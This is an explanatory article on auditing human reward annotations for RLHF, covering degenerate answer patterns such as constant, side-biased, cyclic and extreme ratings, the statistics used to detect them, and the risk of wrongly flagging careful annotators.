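# Auditing human reward annotations for degenerate patterns and annotator behaviour

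## What are human reward annotations, and when is an answer pattern degenerate?

A reward annotation is a human judgement of an AI system's output, recorded in a form a computer can learn from, such as "this answer is better than that one" or "this summary deserves 4 out of 5". Developers collect many of these judgements and train a reward model to predict them. They then adjust the AI system so that the reward model scores its outputs highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who give the judgements, called annotators, may be crowd workers, contractors, students or ordinary users of a product.

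Annotators' preparation varies a good deal. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a platform for collecting feedback on robots and game-playing agents, used about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. *OSReward* (2026), which tests reward models for agents that operate computers, used six computer-science graduate students, who had to write out their reasoning for every verdict, partly to discourage snap judgements. An annotator can finish most annotation tasks without judging anything. Auditors can't tell from a single click whether the annotator made a judgement, so they look at many answers from the same person.

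### The forms an annotation takes

The most common form of human reward annotation is the comparison. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) represent each comparison as a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the annotator preferred. For example, suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a six-year-old could follow. Response A describes sunlight bouncing around in the air, response B opens with "Rayleigh scattering", and the annotator picks A. Some interfaces also allow a tie.

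A graded choice also shows how strong the preference is. The annotator of the sky question now chooses from options ranging from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and might pick "A slightly better".

To give a rating, an annotator judges one output at a time. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, an annotator might read the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and score it on a 100-point scale. Uni-RLHF offers a much coarser scale, on which annotators rate a clip of an agent's behaviour as good, average or bad.

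Interfaces can also ask for separate ratings of the same item on several criteria, so a summary might get 5 for accuracy and 2 for brevity. Yuan and colleagues instead asked annotators which of two clips of a simulated walking robot was better on each criterion, including speed, stride and torso height.

Annotators can also reward an acting agent step by step. In TAMER and COACH, two families of training methods, a person watches the agent and signals whether individual steps are right or wrong, for instance "wrong" when it walks away from the key it needs to open a door. In OSReward, the annotator also sees the agent's run step by step, in a replay, but gives one verdict on the whole run.

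### How comparisons train a reward model

A reward model gives each output a number. To learn those numbers from comparisons it needs a rule connecting scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here P(A preferred to B) is the predicted probability that an annotator picks output A over output B, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two outputs, given the same prompt. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with e ≈ 2.718, turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 of 100 annotators would pick A. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference.

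For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. With the scores above, a click on A gives a penalty of 0.31 and a click on B gives 1.31. The more surprising choice therefore changes the scores more, whether the annotator had a good reason for it or never read the responses. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so the same clicks still affect it.

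Liu and colleagues point out that the standard set-up treats each label as a draw from the population's real preferences, so if 80 per cent of people prefer A, an annotator picks A with probability 0.8. Their more realistic version adds a careless state in which the annotator flips a fair coin. Someone who is careful on 70 per cent of items then picks A with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, and a reward model fitted to such answers learns a smaller gap between the two scores. The coin flip is a convenient assumption, and people who have stopped reading may answer in a much more regular pattern.

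### The table an audit starts from

Seeing that regularity takes a table with one row per answer and at least six columns. Here is an invented fragment from a comparison task:

| Annotator | Item | Output chosen | Side showing A | Seconds taken | Place in session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 204 | A | left | 4 | 1 |
| 17 | 381 | B | right | 3 | 2 |
| 17 | 95 | B | right | 4 | 3 |
| 17 | 412 | A | left | 3 | 4 |
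| 22 | 204 | B | right | 41 | 1 |
| 22 | 381 | B | left | 35 | 2 |

Annotator 17 clicked the option on the left all four times. The choices look balanced if the display side is ignored, because two were for A and two were for B. Four answers are weak evidence, since a fair coin has a one in eight chance of landing the same way four times in a row. For twenty answers, the chance is about one in 500,000.

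Real audits use the same columns. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) reports three checks on the annotators in its dataset, who rated how beautiful images and videos are. The checks compared each person's repeated ratings of the same item, measured how often each person gave their most common score, and counted suspiciously fast responses. All three require annotator IDs. The repeat check also requires item IDs, and the speed check requires timing data.

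Many public datasets omit annotator identities. If ten annotators give 1,000 ratings and half are 5s, five people may have given 5 to everything while the other five never used it, or all ten may have given 5 about half the time. Without identities, an auditor can't distinguish these cases, or measure how much each annotator agrees with the others and how consistent each one's own ratings are.

If the interface shuffles the sides and the publisher drops the column that records display order, annotator 17 appears to choose at random, picking A half the time whatever its quality. Auditors also need response times to find answers given faster than reading speed, and the order of answers within a session to find cycles or a decline towards the end.

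Some checks are possible only if the study was designed for them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question in *Position* whether RLHF data contain real preferences, and they list what each check requires: repeated items to test stability over time, equivalent items phrased differently to test sensitivity to wording, and randomised presentation to test order effects. They chose the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets because the same person rarely rates the same output more than once in the more widely used RLHF datasets.

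Audits can also be misled by what data collectors delete. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), excludes more than 350 annotators who failed repeated quality checks. Removing them is sensible, but anyone who audits only the cleaned data will overestimate how good the annotators were. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) considered 22 datasets and found two that kept both individual answers and the answers of known bad annotators.

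### Degenerate patterns

A degenerate pattern is a sequence of answers that depends little or not at all on what the annotator was judging. The main kinds, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 unless the example shows otherwise:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Constant | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Near-constant | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Always the same side | left, left, left, left, whichever output is there |
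| Same score on all criteria | accuracy 3, clarity 3, tone 3; on the next item 5, 5, 5 |
| Endpoints only | 1, 5, 5, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5 |
| Repeating cycle | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 |
| Random | 2, 5, 1, 4, 4, 3, 1, 5, unrelated to the items |

Survey researchers call constant answering straightlining. Auditors set the cut-off for near-constant answering in different ways. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) excluded anyone who gave identical responses on more than 80 per cent of tasks (more than 40 of 50). XPASS-Vis instead flagged people whose share of identical responses was far above the group's average.

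An annotator who gives an item the same score on all criteria may well have read it and formed a view of it, since the scores change between items, for example from all 3s to all 5s. But the scores don't distinguish between accuracy, clarity and tone, so the three columns hold only as much information as one. A repeating cycle of answers is easy to miss because it spreads answers evenly over the options it uses. The count for each option looks normal, and the pattern is visible only in the order of the answers.

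Random answering can't be detected from the sequence of answers alone, because a conscientious annotator with a varied batch of items could also produce 2, 5, 1, 4, 4, 3. Detecting it requires other information, such as other people's answers, a repeated item or a question with a known answer.

Similarly, eight 1s in a row are correct if all eight outputs contain the same gross error. An auditor can see the sequence in the table but has to infer that the scores don't depend on the outputs. That inference is stronger when other annotators found clear differences among the same outputs.

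### What may lie behind a pattern

An annotator might give 5 out of 5 to forty summaries in a row for several reasons, and the recorded scores would be the same in each case. The annotator may have stopped reading, or may have misunderstood the question and taken 5 to mean "contains nothing offensive". They may habitually score high and save low scores for very bad summaries, or they may have no opinion but be required to choose a score. The summaries may also all be good.

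Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research for two of these causes, neither of which requires the annotator to be lazy. The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. Their example is a PRISM annotator who saw the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. It is hard to form a considered view of such a greeting. The second is a difference in how annotators interpret the criterion. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply their own meaning consistently.

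Low-effort answering has a well-developed theory. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes four steps in answering a question properly: work out what it means, search memory for relevant material, combine that material into a judgement, and translate the judgement into one of the options. Tired or unmotivated respondents put less effort into these steps, which he calls satisficing, a term borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon for settling on something good enough. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly and may take the first acceptable option they meet. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory search and the judgement. They can then give every object the same reasonable-looking rating, or pick at random.

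Several degenerate patterns fall out of this account quite naturally. An annotator who reads the left-hand response, finds it acceptable and clicks will produce a run of lefts. So will one who reads nothing. Krosnick names three conditions that make satisficing more likely, and Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, a review of 141 studies, give his formula:

p(satisficing) = a₁ × task difficulty / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

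The a's are weights. The ratio can exceed 1, so it is better read as a ranking of situations than as a literal probability. Its main claim is that ability and motivation multiply, so halving both makes the ratio four times as large. Long sessions comparing difficult texts for a fixed fee per item would seem to raise the ratio through at least two of its terms, difficulty and motivation, and the Community Alignment team reports that crowd annotators tend to put speed ahead of attention.

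The evidence for satisficing theory is stronger for some patterns than for others. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 studies and counted how many found a behaviour to be more common under conditions that should encourage satisficing. For effects of the order in which options appear, 22 studies fitted the theory and 6 contradicted it. For giving the same rating to many items, 15 fitted and 12 contradicted it, which is weak support for a warning sign that 37 of the studies had used. Only two studies examined random answering. Very few researchers had tried to measure satisficing directly, and most observed the pattern and assumed the cause. Rating every item a 4 is therefore poor evidence of low effort on its own.

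### Two ideas of a spammer

Crowdsourcing researchers call annotators whose answers are worthless "spammers", but they disagree about how spammers behave. In *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, Raykar and Yu (2011) describe them as assigning labels randomly, for example without looking at the item. Fleisig and colleagues compare this with work by Rothwell and co-authors, who describe spammers as intentionally giving repeated patterns of answers to finish quickly. The two accounts also differ on intent, which is hard to determine from a table of answers. Fleisig and colleagues also cite a taxonomy of annotators by Gadiraju and co-authors, who warn that genuine annotators sometimes behave like spammers and can fail an attention check for innocent reasons.

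A spammer can be defined as someone whose chance of giving each answer is the same whatever the item. This covers both someone who flips a fair coin and someone who always answers "no". But if the majority answer is "no" on 80 per cent of items, the constant annotator matches the majority 80 per cent of the time and the coin-flipper 50 per cent, so a filter that removes people for disagreeing will catch the coin-flipper first. In the two datasets Fleisig and colleagues could study, most known spammers had answer distributions much like everyone else's, and the minority who stood out tended to give answers that varied unusually little.

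## How are uniform and low-diversity answers measured?

Auditors can use five simple measures to find annotators whose ratings hardly vary. They can calculate each one from a single annotator's answers, without seeing other people's judgements or knowing which outputs were good.

Suppose three annotators rate the same ten chatbot replies from 1 to 5:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4
- B: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
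- C: 5, 4, 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 3

Annotators A and B rate the ten replies without reading them, while C reads and carefully judges all ten. Four of the five measures apply to these ratings, but the fifth does not because it needs several criteria per item.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| Mode proportion | 100% | 20% | 30% |
| Entropy, in bits | 0 | 2.32 | 2.25 |
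| Entropy, as a share of its maximum | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Longest run of identical answers | 10 | 1 | 1 |

A stands out on every row. B looks at least as diverse as C on every row, although B's answers are worthless. These measures detect constant answering but not arbitrary answering.

### Standard deviation, mode proportion and entropy

The standard deviation measures how far an annotator's ratings typically lie from that annotator's own average:

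s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n )

Here xᵢ is each rating, x̄ is the average and n is the number of ratings. C's average is 3.3, the squared distances from it add up to 16.1, and the square root of 16.1/10 is 1.27. (Many statistics programs divide by n − 1, which would give 1.34.) Survey researchers call this measure intra-individual response variability. Yentes and Wilhelm (2023), in *Procedures for Computing Indices of Careless Responding*, the manual for a free software package, note that some researchers flag people with very low values as likely straightliners, while others flag people with very high values as likely random answerers.

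*The Response Entropy Index* (Tawa, 2021) points out that the standard deviation combines how many different options a person uses with how far apart those options are. On a six-point scale, answers that are half 1s and half 6s have a standard deviation of 2.5, while answers that are half 2s and half 5s have one of 1.5, although both sets use two options equally often. The difference matters for fairness. In Tawa's cleaned survey data, entropy did not differ by race, but Asian, Black and Latino participants had higher standard deviations than white participants, so a cut-off for high standard deviations would have flagged them more often.

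The mode proportion is the number of times an annotator gave their most frequent answer, divided by their total number of answers. C gave three 4s in ten ratings, so C's mode proportion is 0.3. This is the easiest measure to explain to an annotator who wants to know why they were flagged, but it doesn't show how the other answers are distributed. An annotator who gives half 4s and half 5s scores 0.5, and so does one who gives half 4s and spreads the rest across the other ratings.

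Entropy takes all the options into account:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers that fell on option k, and an unused option adds nothing to the entropy. C's shares for options 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The corresponding terms are 0.332, 0.464, 0.464, 0.521 and 0.464, which add up to 2.25 bits. An even split between two options gives exactly one bit, whether the options are 1 and 5 or 3 and 4. The maximum for K options is log₂K, or 2.32 bits for five, so C's entropy is 97 per cent of the maximum.

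Entropy doesn't account for the distance between options, so a mix of 3s and 4s gets the same score as a mix of 1s and 5s in the same proportions. Entropy, the standard deviation and the mode proportion don't depend on the order of the answers, so none of them can reveal a cycle like B's.

### Runs and cycles

The longstring index, as survey researchers call it, is the largest number of times in a row that an annotator gave the same answer, so it depends on the order of the answers. In *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions*, each participant saw the questions in a different random order, so the researchers had to recover those orders from the survey software before they could count runs.

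A single stray answer cuts a run short. In the near-constant sequence 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, the longest run is only four, while the mode proportion is still 88 per cent. However, the longest run is good for finding annotators who start well and then give up. If an annotator gives 70 careful ratings in the same proportions as C's, then thirty 4s, the standard deviation over the whole session falls only from 1.27 to 1.11, which an auditor could easily miss, but the longest run is at least 30. Auditors can also calculate the standard deviation separately for each part of a session, an option in Yentes and Wilhelm's package. In the last quarter of this session, it would be zero.

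*When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (Welz and Alfons, 2023) extends the idea of a run to repeating patterns, which catches annotators like B. Its LongStringPattern measure looks for a block of answers that repeats, such as 1-2 or 1-2-3, and counts how many consecutive answers belong to the repetition. It tries every block length from one up to the number of options and keeps the largest count. B's block of five occurs twice, so B gets 10, the same as A. C has no repeating block and gets 1. The measure would miss a block longer than the number of options, but Welz and Alfons think careless people are unlikely to use such complicated patterns.

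*Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (Ba, Mancenido and colleagues, 2024) uses Markov chains to look for spammers. These describe how likely each answer is given the one before it. B always gives a 2 after a 1 and a 3 after a 2, so anyone who knows B's last answer can predict the next. Five options allow 25 pairs of consecutive answers, so an auditor needs far more than ten ratings to estimate how often each pair occurs.

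### The same score on every criterion

The fifth measure applies when annotators rate each item on several criteria. It is the share of items on which all criteria got the same score. Suppose someone rates five summaries for accuracy, clarity and tone, and gives 3-3-3, 5-5-5, 2-2-2, 4-4-4 and 4-5-4. Four of the five summaries have identical scores across the criteria, so the share is 80 per cent. The other measures would look normal here, because the scores change a good deal from one summary to the next.

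The expected share of items with matching scores depends on the rating form. An annotator who picks randomly on a five-point scale gives matching scores on 4 per cent of items if there are three criteria, and on 20 per cent if there are two. Quality on one criterion also tends to go with quality on another, since a confused summary may well be inaccurate too. If each of three criteria independently merits a 5 in 90 per cent of summaries, a careful annotator will give 5-5-5 to about 73 per cent of summaries. The measure misses near-matches such as 4-4-5, which an auditor can find by calculating the standard deviation of the scores within each item.

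### Always choosing the same side

Comparisons have only two options, or three with a tie, so diversity measures have little to work with. If the interface randomises which output appears on the left, though, auditors can use a much better test. Suppose an annotator prefers output A to output B with some probability q. A is on the left half the time, so the probability of a left choice is:

½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

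Because q cancels out, a careful annotator picks the left side half the time regardless of their taste or the outputs, even if A is better in every pair. The number of left choices therefore follows a binomial distribution with probability one half, like the number of heads in a series of fair coin flips. Ratings have no such benchmark because the right amount of variety depends on what the annotator saw.

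In n comparisons the expected number of left choices is n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. If L is the number actually observed, the test statistic is:

z = (L − n/2) / (√n/2)

Auditors should drop ties before counting how often an annotator picks each side. An annotator who picks left in 70 of 100 comparisons is 20 above the 50 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 5, so z = 4. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 8 times in 100,000. The same habit is much harder to detect with fewer comparisons, since 7 lefts in 10 gives a z of only 1.26.

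A z of 4 is strong evidence that the side affected the choices, but it doesn't show how. The annotator may have read 60 pairs properly, picking left in about 30 of them, and clicked left on the other 40 without reading. Or they may have read all 100 pairs and picked left in the 40 where the two outputs seemed equally good. *GPM* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of this kind, in which each answer is a serious judgement with probability ε and otherwise comes from an irregular habit, such as repeating one label. It classes annotators as spammers if their ε is below 0.5. This annotator's ε would be about 0.6, so they would not be classed as a spammer.

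The side test also misses anyone who alternates left and right or clicks at random, since both habits give about 50 lefts in 100.

### Testing a thousand annotators at once

Researchers commonly treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time (p below 0.05). In a pool of 1,000 careful annotators, that rule will flag about 50. If the pool also contains 20 people who always click left, the rule will flag about 70 people, most of them careful annotators.

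The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 annotators the threshold becomes 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and the chance of flagging any careful annotator is at most 5 per cent. This threshold is strict enough that the annotator with 70 lefts in 100, whose p-value is about 0.00008, would not be flagged. With 71 lefts the p-value would be about 0.00003, and the annotator would be flagged.

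The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the people flagged. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no bigger than 0.05 × rank / number of tests, and flags everyone up to that rank. If 40 people in the pool of 1,000 have very small p-values, the threshold at rank 40 is 0.002, which is 40 times as high as Bonferroni's.

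Running several checks on each annotator produces more false alarms, just as testing more annotators does. With five independent checks at the 5 per cent level, a careful annotator has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one.

### Where to put the cut-off

Unlike the side test, the diversity and run measures have no known chance distribution, so auditors have to choose a cut-off in some other way. In *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026) write that they know of no well-grounded rule for choosing one, and that small changes in the cut-off have repeatedly led to quite different numbers of people being flagged.

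Fixed cut-offs are the most common choice. For the longest run, *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* (Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs, 2021) flags six identical answers in a row. Welz and Alfons flag more than six, and *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* cites a recommendation of more than seven. None of these cut-offs would have worked in *More than just noise*, where the longest run averaged 9.27 among people who passed an attention check and 15.15 among those who failed it. The measure separated the two groups, but at a much higher value.

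*A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* explains that no cut-off can apply everywhere, because careful people's values depend on at least three features of the questionnaire.

- **The number of items.** Someone who flips a coin between 1 and 5 has a 4 per cent chance of a run of seven or more in 10 answers, and roughly a two in three chance in 150. Short batches also make the other measures unreliable. *ADHD Characteristics Are Linked to Divergent Risk-Taking Behaviors* pooled three questionnaires because the standard deviation is said to work best over 25 to 150 items.
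- **The width of the scale.** Stretch a scale from 1–5 to 0–100 and the same spread of opinion gives a standard deviation 25 times as large. Entropy has a different problem. Ten ratings can't have more than log₂10 = 3.32 bits, so an annotator who gives ten different scores from 0 to 100 reaches only half the maximum of 6.66 bits.
- **How much the items differ.** If the outputs range from excellent to terrible, careful ratings will vary. If they are all much the same, careful ratings will be too.

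Some auditors avoid a fixed number by measuring each person's distance from the group. *Effects of Response Option Order* removed anyone whose answers had a standard deviation more than two standard deviations from the group's average, and placed the cut-off for runs at the bend in a plot of everyone's values. This adjusts for the questionnaire, but it assumes that careless people are rare. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators are constant, with a standard deviation of 0, and the rest all have a standard deviation of 1.2. The group's average is 0.84 and the spread around it is 0.55, so the lower cut-off is 0.84 − 1.10 = −0.26. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so all the constant annotators pass. Even when everyone is careful, the rule flags about 5 per cent of people if the values follow a bell curve.

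Comparing annotators with simulated ones deals with both problems but takes more work. For each item an annotator rated, the auditor randomly draws one of the ratings other people gave it. Together, these draws form a simulated annotator who saw the same items and shares the group's opinions. The auditor repeats this 10,000 times and flags the real annotator if the standard deviation of their ratings is lower than in, say, 99 per cent of the simulations. An annotator with an easy batch is therefore compared with simulated annotators who had the same batch. The method needs several ratings per item, and if many of the other annotators were careless, the simulated ones will be too.

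To test whether a run of identical answers is unusually long, the auditor can shuffle the annotator's answers many times and count how often a run at least as long appears. This helps distinguish an unusual order from a tendency to choose one score often. The test can't flag A, because shuffling ten 4s changes nothing.

Pairs of opposite questions can also help detect uniform answers. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* examined 33,626 short questionnaires that asked students, among other things, how anxious and how relaxed they felt. The two answers should move in opposite directions. In questionnaires whose answers had a standard deviation of 0.5 or less, they rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.94. Where at least 60 per cent of the answers were the same, the relationship flattened out. The positive correlation is partly arithmetic,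 because any two answers in a nearly constant questionnaire have to be nearly equal. Still, few students can be very anxious and very relaxed at once. Reward annotation forms seldom include such opposites, but a developer could add them, for example by asking both how clear and how confusing a reply is.

### When careful annotators look constant

Modern chatbots answer many everyday questions well, so a batch of outputs may contain few failures. Suppose 95 of 100 replies deserve a 5 and the other five deserve a 3, and an annotator rates them all correctly. The standard deviation is 0.44, the mode proportion is 95 per cent and the entropy is 0.29 bits, or 12 per cent of the maximum. The five 3s divide the 5s into at most six runs, so at least one run has 16 or more. The annotator would therefore fail every run cut-off above, as well as the 80 per cent limit on identical responses in the virtual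 try-on study, despite making no mistakes.

Bayes' rule shows how suspicious a run of identical ratings is, given how many outputs deserve that rating. Suppose 10 per cent of annotators give 5 to everything, the rest are careful, and one annotator has given ten 5s in a row. If half of all outputs deserve a 5, a careful annotator would do this in only one of every 1,024 batches of ten, and the probability that this annotator gives 5 to everything is 99 per cent. If 90 per cent of outputs deserve a 5, a careful annotator would do it in 35 per cent of batches, and the probability drops to 24 per cent.

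Mixture models apply the same reasoning to a whole dataset. They assume that some people answer according to the items and others don't, estimate how each group behaves, and give each person a probability of being careless. Uglanova and colleagues tested one on simulated surveys in which 10 per cent of 500 people were careless. When all the questions were worded in the same direction and closely reflected the same trait, careful people tended to repeat one answer, and the model's estimate of the share of straightliners fell as low as 6 per cent. Adding questions made that estimate worse. To classify individuals, Uglanova and colleagues recommend at least ten varied questions, some worded in the opposite direction, or at least 20 if all are worded the same way.

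Reversed questions help because a careful person has to change their answer when the wording flips. Randomised sides have the same effect in comparisons. For ratings, the nearest equivalent is to include some clearly bad outputs in every batch.

Where that is impossible, auditors can require more evidence before removing anyone. *ADHD-related mental health and school impairments across educational stages* describes the same difficulty with parents of severely depressed children, who may honestly give the highest score to every symptom. The researchers excluded only people flagged by three indices at once: a run of ten or more identical answers, zero variability, and an unusual combination of answers compared with the rest of the sample. Requiring both of the first two adds little, because zero variability over ten or more questions always produces a run of at least ten, so in practice the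 third index decided who stayed.

### How well the measures detect simulated carelessness

Researchers can check the measures on simulated data, where they know who was careless. Schroeders and colleagues simulated answers to a 60-question personality survey with five options per question, based on real people's answers, and made 10 per cent of the respondents careless in one of three ways. The table shows the share of careless respondents that each measure caught.

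| How the careless respondents answered | Longest run (six or more) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| At random, all options equally likely | 1% | 80% |
| At random, mostly near the midpoint | 37% | 68% |
| In a repeating cycle | 20% | 76% |

The run measure did badly partly because Schroeders and colleagues left out constant answering, the pattern it is meant to detect. It also flagged 7 per cent of the careful respondents. Since careful respondents outnumbered careless ones nine to one, fewer than a quarter of those it flagged in the cycle condition were careless.

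The reported results for the standard deviation overstate how well it would work in a real audit, because Schroeders and colleagues tried flagging both low and high values and kept whichever worked better. Answers spread evenly over five options have a standard deviation of 1.41, while the study's midpoint-heavy answers have about 0.89. Whether low or high values are suspicious can therefore depend on the type of carelessness, which a real auditor doesn't know in advance.

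Tawa's test of entropy had the same problem. Tawa mixed three kinds of careless answers into those of 500 real people who had answered 20 questions on a six-point scale. High entropy identified computer-made answers that used all six options equally, and low entropy identified answers from people told to rush through the survey. Adding entropy to eight other indices did not help detect computer-made answers that clustered around the middle of the scale, because such answers have about as much variety as honest ones.

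Welz and Alfons simulated a much longer survey of 300 questions, in which careless participants started out attentive and stopped paying attention at some point. Flagging participants whose longest run of identical answers exceeded six caught every straightliner but hardly anyone who answered randomly or in cycles. It worked better than expected on people who picked randomly between the two ends of the scale, because a long run is likely to occur by chance with only two options and many questions.

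They then combined LongStringPattern with a measure of inconsistency. For the latter, they trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct each person's answers. The network learns which answers usually go together, so it reconstructs careful answers well and random ones badly. They used a statistical test to look for the point at which either measure jumps. With a mixture of four careless styles, the combination missed 18 to 26 per cent of careless participants, far fewer than either measure alone, and its estimate of when they stopped answering carefully was off by only two or three questions on average. It found almost all the straightliners and cyclers, even when the survey had only 60 questions. But it missed more than half of the random answerers, and at least 85 per cent of people who picked randomly among the three middle options.

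People who answer carelessly on purpose are harder to catch than simulated careless respondents. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, asked Swiss conscripts to rate an officer candidate on 60 questions, after telling some of them to finish quickly without getting caught. Goldammer and colleagues scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random careless person as more suspicious than a random careful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The longest run scored 0.64 and the standard deviation 0.62. Neither beat guessing when the conscripts were careless only in the last third of the survey.

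Response time alone scored 0.87, and adding the two variety measures raised the score only to 0.89. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of careful people, the three measures together detected 63 per cent of the fully careless, while a set of 14 indices detected 73 per cent. The conscripts had been told to avoid detection, which may have discouraged them from giving constant answers. *Comment on Goldammer et al. (2020)* raises a similar objection to an earlier experiment.

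## Does rating at the ends of the scale show carelessness?

A fourth annotator, D, rates the same ten chatbot replies as A, B and C, and gives 5, 5, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1. D gives a 5 to every reply that C, the careful annotator, scored 4 or 5, and a 1 to every reply that C scored 3 or lower. D never uses 2, 3 or 4, and the entropy of D's ratings is only 1 bit, less than half of C's. An auditor who relied on entropy would probably flag D despite this consistency with C.

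### Endpoint use, midpoint use and leniency

Endpoint use is the share of an annotator's ratings that fall on the lowest or highest option. Midpoint use is the share that fall on the middle one:

endpoint use = (lowest ratings + highest ratings) / n

midpoint use = middle ratings / n

An annotator who picks at random on a five-point scale chooses one of the two endpoints 40 per cent of the time. On a scale from 1 to 100, the same annotator chooses exactly 1 or 100 only 2 per cent of the time, so auditors have to count a band at each end, such as the bottom and top five points. The result depends on how wide they make these bands.

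In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) convert every scale to run from 0 to 1 and average how far a person's answers are from the midpoint, which avoids choosing a band. The result is 0 for someone who always picks the middle and 0.5 for someone who always picks an end. C scores 0.275 and D scores 0.5.

Leniency compares an annotator's ratings with other people's ratings of the same items:

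leniency = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the annotator's rating of item i and mᵢ is the mean of everyone else's ratings of it. The result is positive for a generous annotator and negative for a harsh one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) similarly compares language models that grade answers to medical questions, to test whether they favour answers from their own family of models. Both scores are for the same answer, so an easier question or a better student can't explain the difference, though either could raise an annotator's plain average.

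| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint use | 0% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Midpoint use | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Leniency | +0.90 | −0.43 | −0.03 | −0.43 |
| Correlation with C | none | −0.50 | 1 | 0.87 |

A's correlation with C is undefined because A's ratings never vary. B and D have the same leniency, although B read nothing and D read everything. Leniency also depends on who else is in the group. Without A's ten 4s, D's leniency would be −0.15.

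### What an extreme annotator's ratings keep

Ten replies make 45 pairs, and C scored the two replies differently in 39 of them. D put 25 of those 39 in the same order as C, reversed none, and gave equal scores in the other 14. So D's ratings keep most of the ordering but lose nearly all the information about how far apart the replies are. D's scores for a reply that C rated 3 and one that C rated 4 differ by four points, as much as D's scores for the replies C rated worst and best.

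The lost distances matter if a developer averages ratings. If C and D are the only annotators, a reply that C scored 3 averages 2 and one that C scored 4 averages 4.5, so C's one-point difference becomes 2.5 points. If the developer turns the ratings into comparisons instead, D contributes 25 correct comparisons and 20 ties.

An annotator who chooses between 1 and 5 by flipping a coin also has an endpoint use of 100 per cent, and will usually have an entropy close to D's 1 bit. An auditor can tell this annotator from D only by comparing their ratings with someone else's. A coin-flipper would divide C's scores cleanly into a high group and a low group, as D did, about once in 256 attempts.

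### Extreme response style

"Extreme response style" is survey researchers' term for a stable habit of choosing the end options, whatever the question. One person's "strongly agree" may express the same opinion as another person's "agree". To distinguish this style from a lapse, an auditor should check whether the annotator's endpoint use is similar across batches and unrelated topics. If an annotator uses the whole scale for 70 items and only the ends for the last 30, tiredness is a better explanation than style.

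Some social groups tend to answer nearer the ends of the scale than others. Wightman and colleagues analysed the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to questions about values and opinions. They measured how well each person's answers matched those of an imaginary respondent who always picks the midpoint of the scale. The average match differed between groups defined by characteristics such as education, income and religion.

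Wightman and colleagues attribute these differences to response style, reasoning that the imaginary respondent holds no opinions. That conclusion seems premature, because a group with stronger opinions would also answer further from the middle, so distance from the midpoint doesn't show which explanation is right.

If some racial groups use the ends of the scale more than others, that would explain why Tawa found racial differences in standard deviation but not in entropy. Whatever the cause, an auditor who removes people for extreme ratings may remove people from some groups more often than from others.

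Comparisons between countries depend on measurement invariance, meaning that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who found that value scores from the World Values Survey lack it outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Other researchers found better results for the European survey's shorter questionnaire on personal values. Reward annotation projects also recruit from many countries. If scores average 80 in one country and 70 in another, the difference may reflect different rating habits, different opinions or different outputs being rated.

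### Extreme ratings in three datasets

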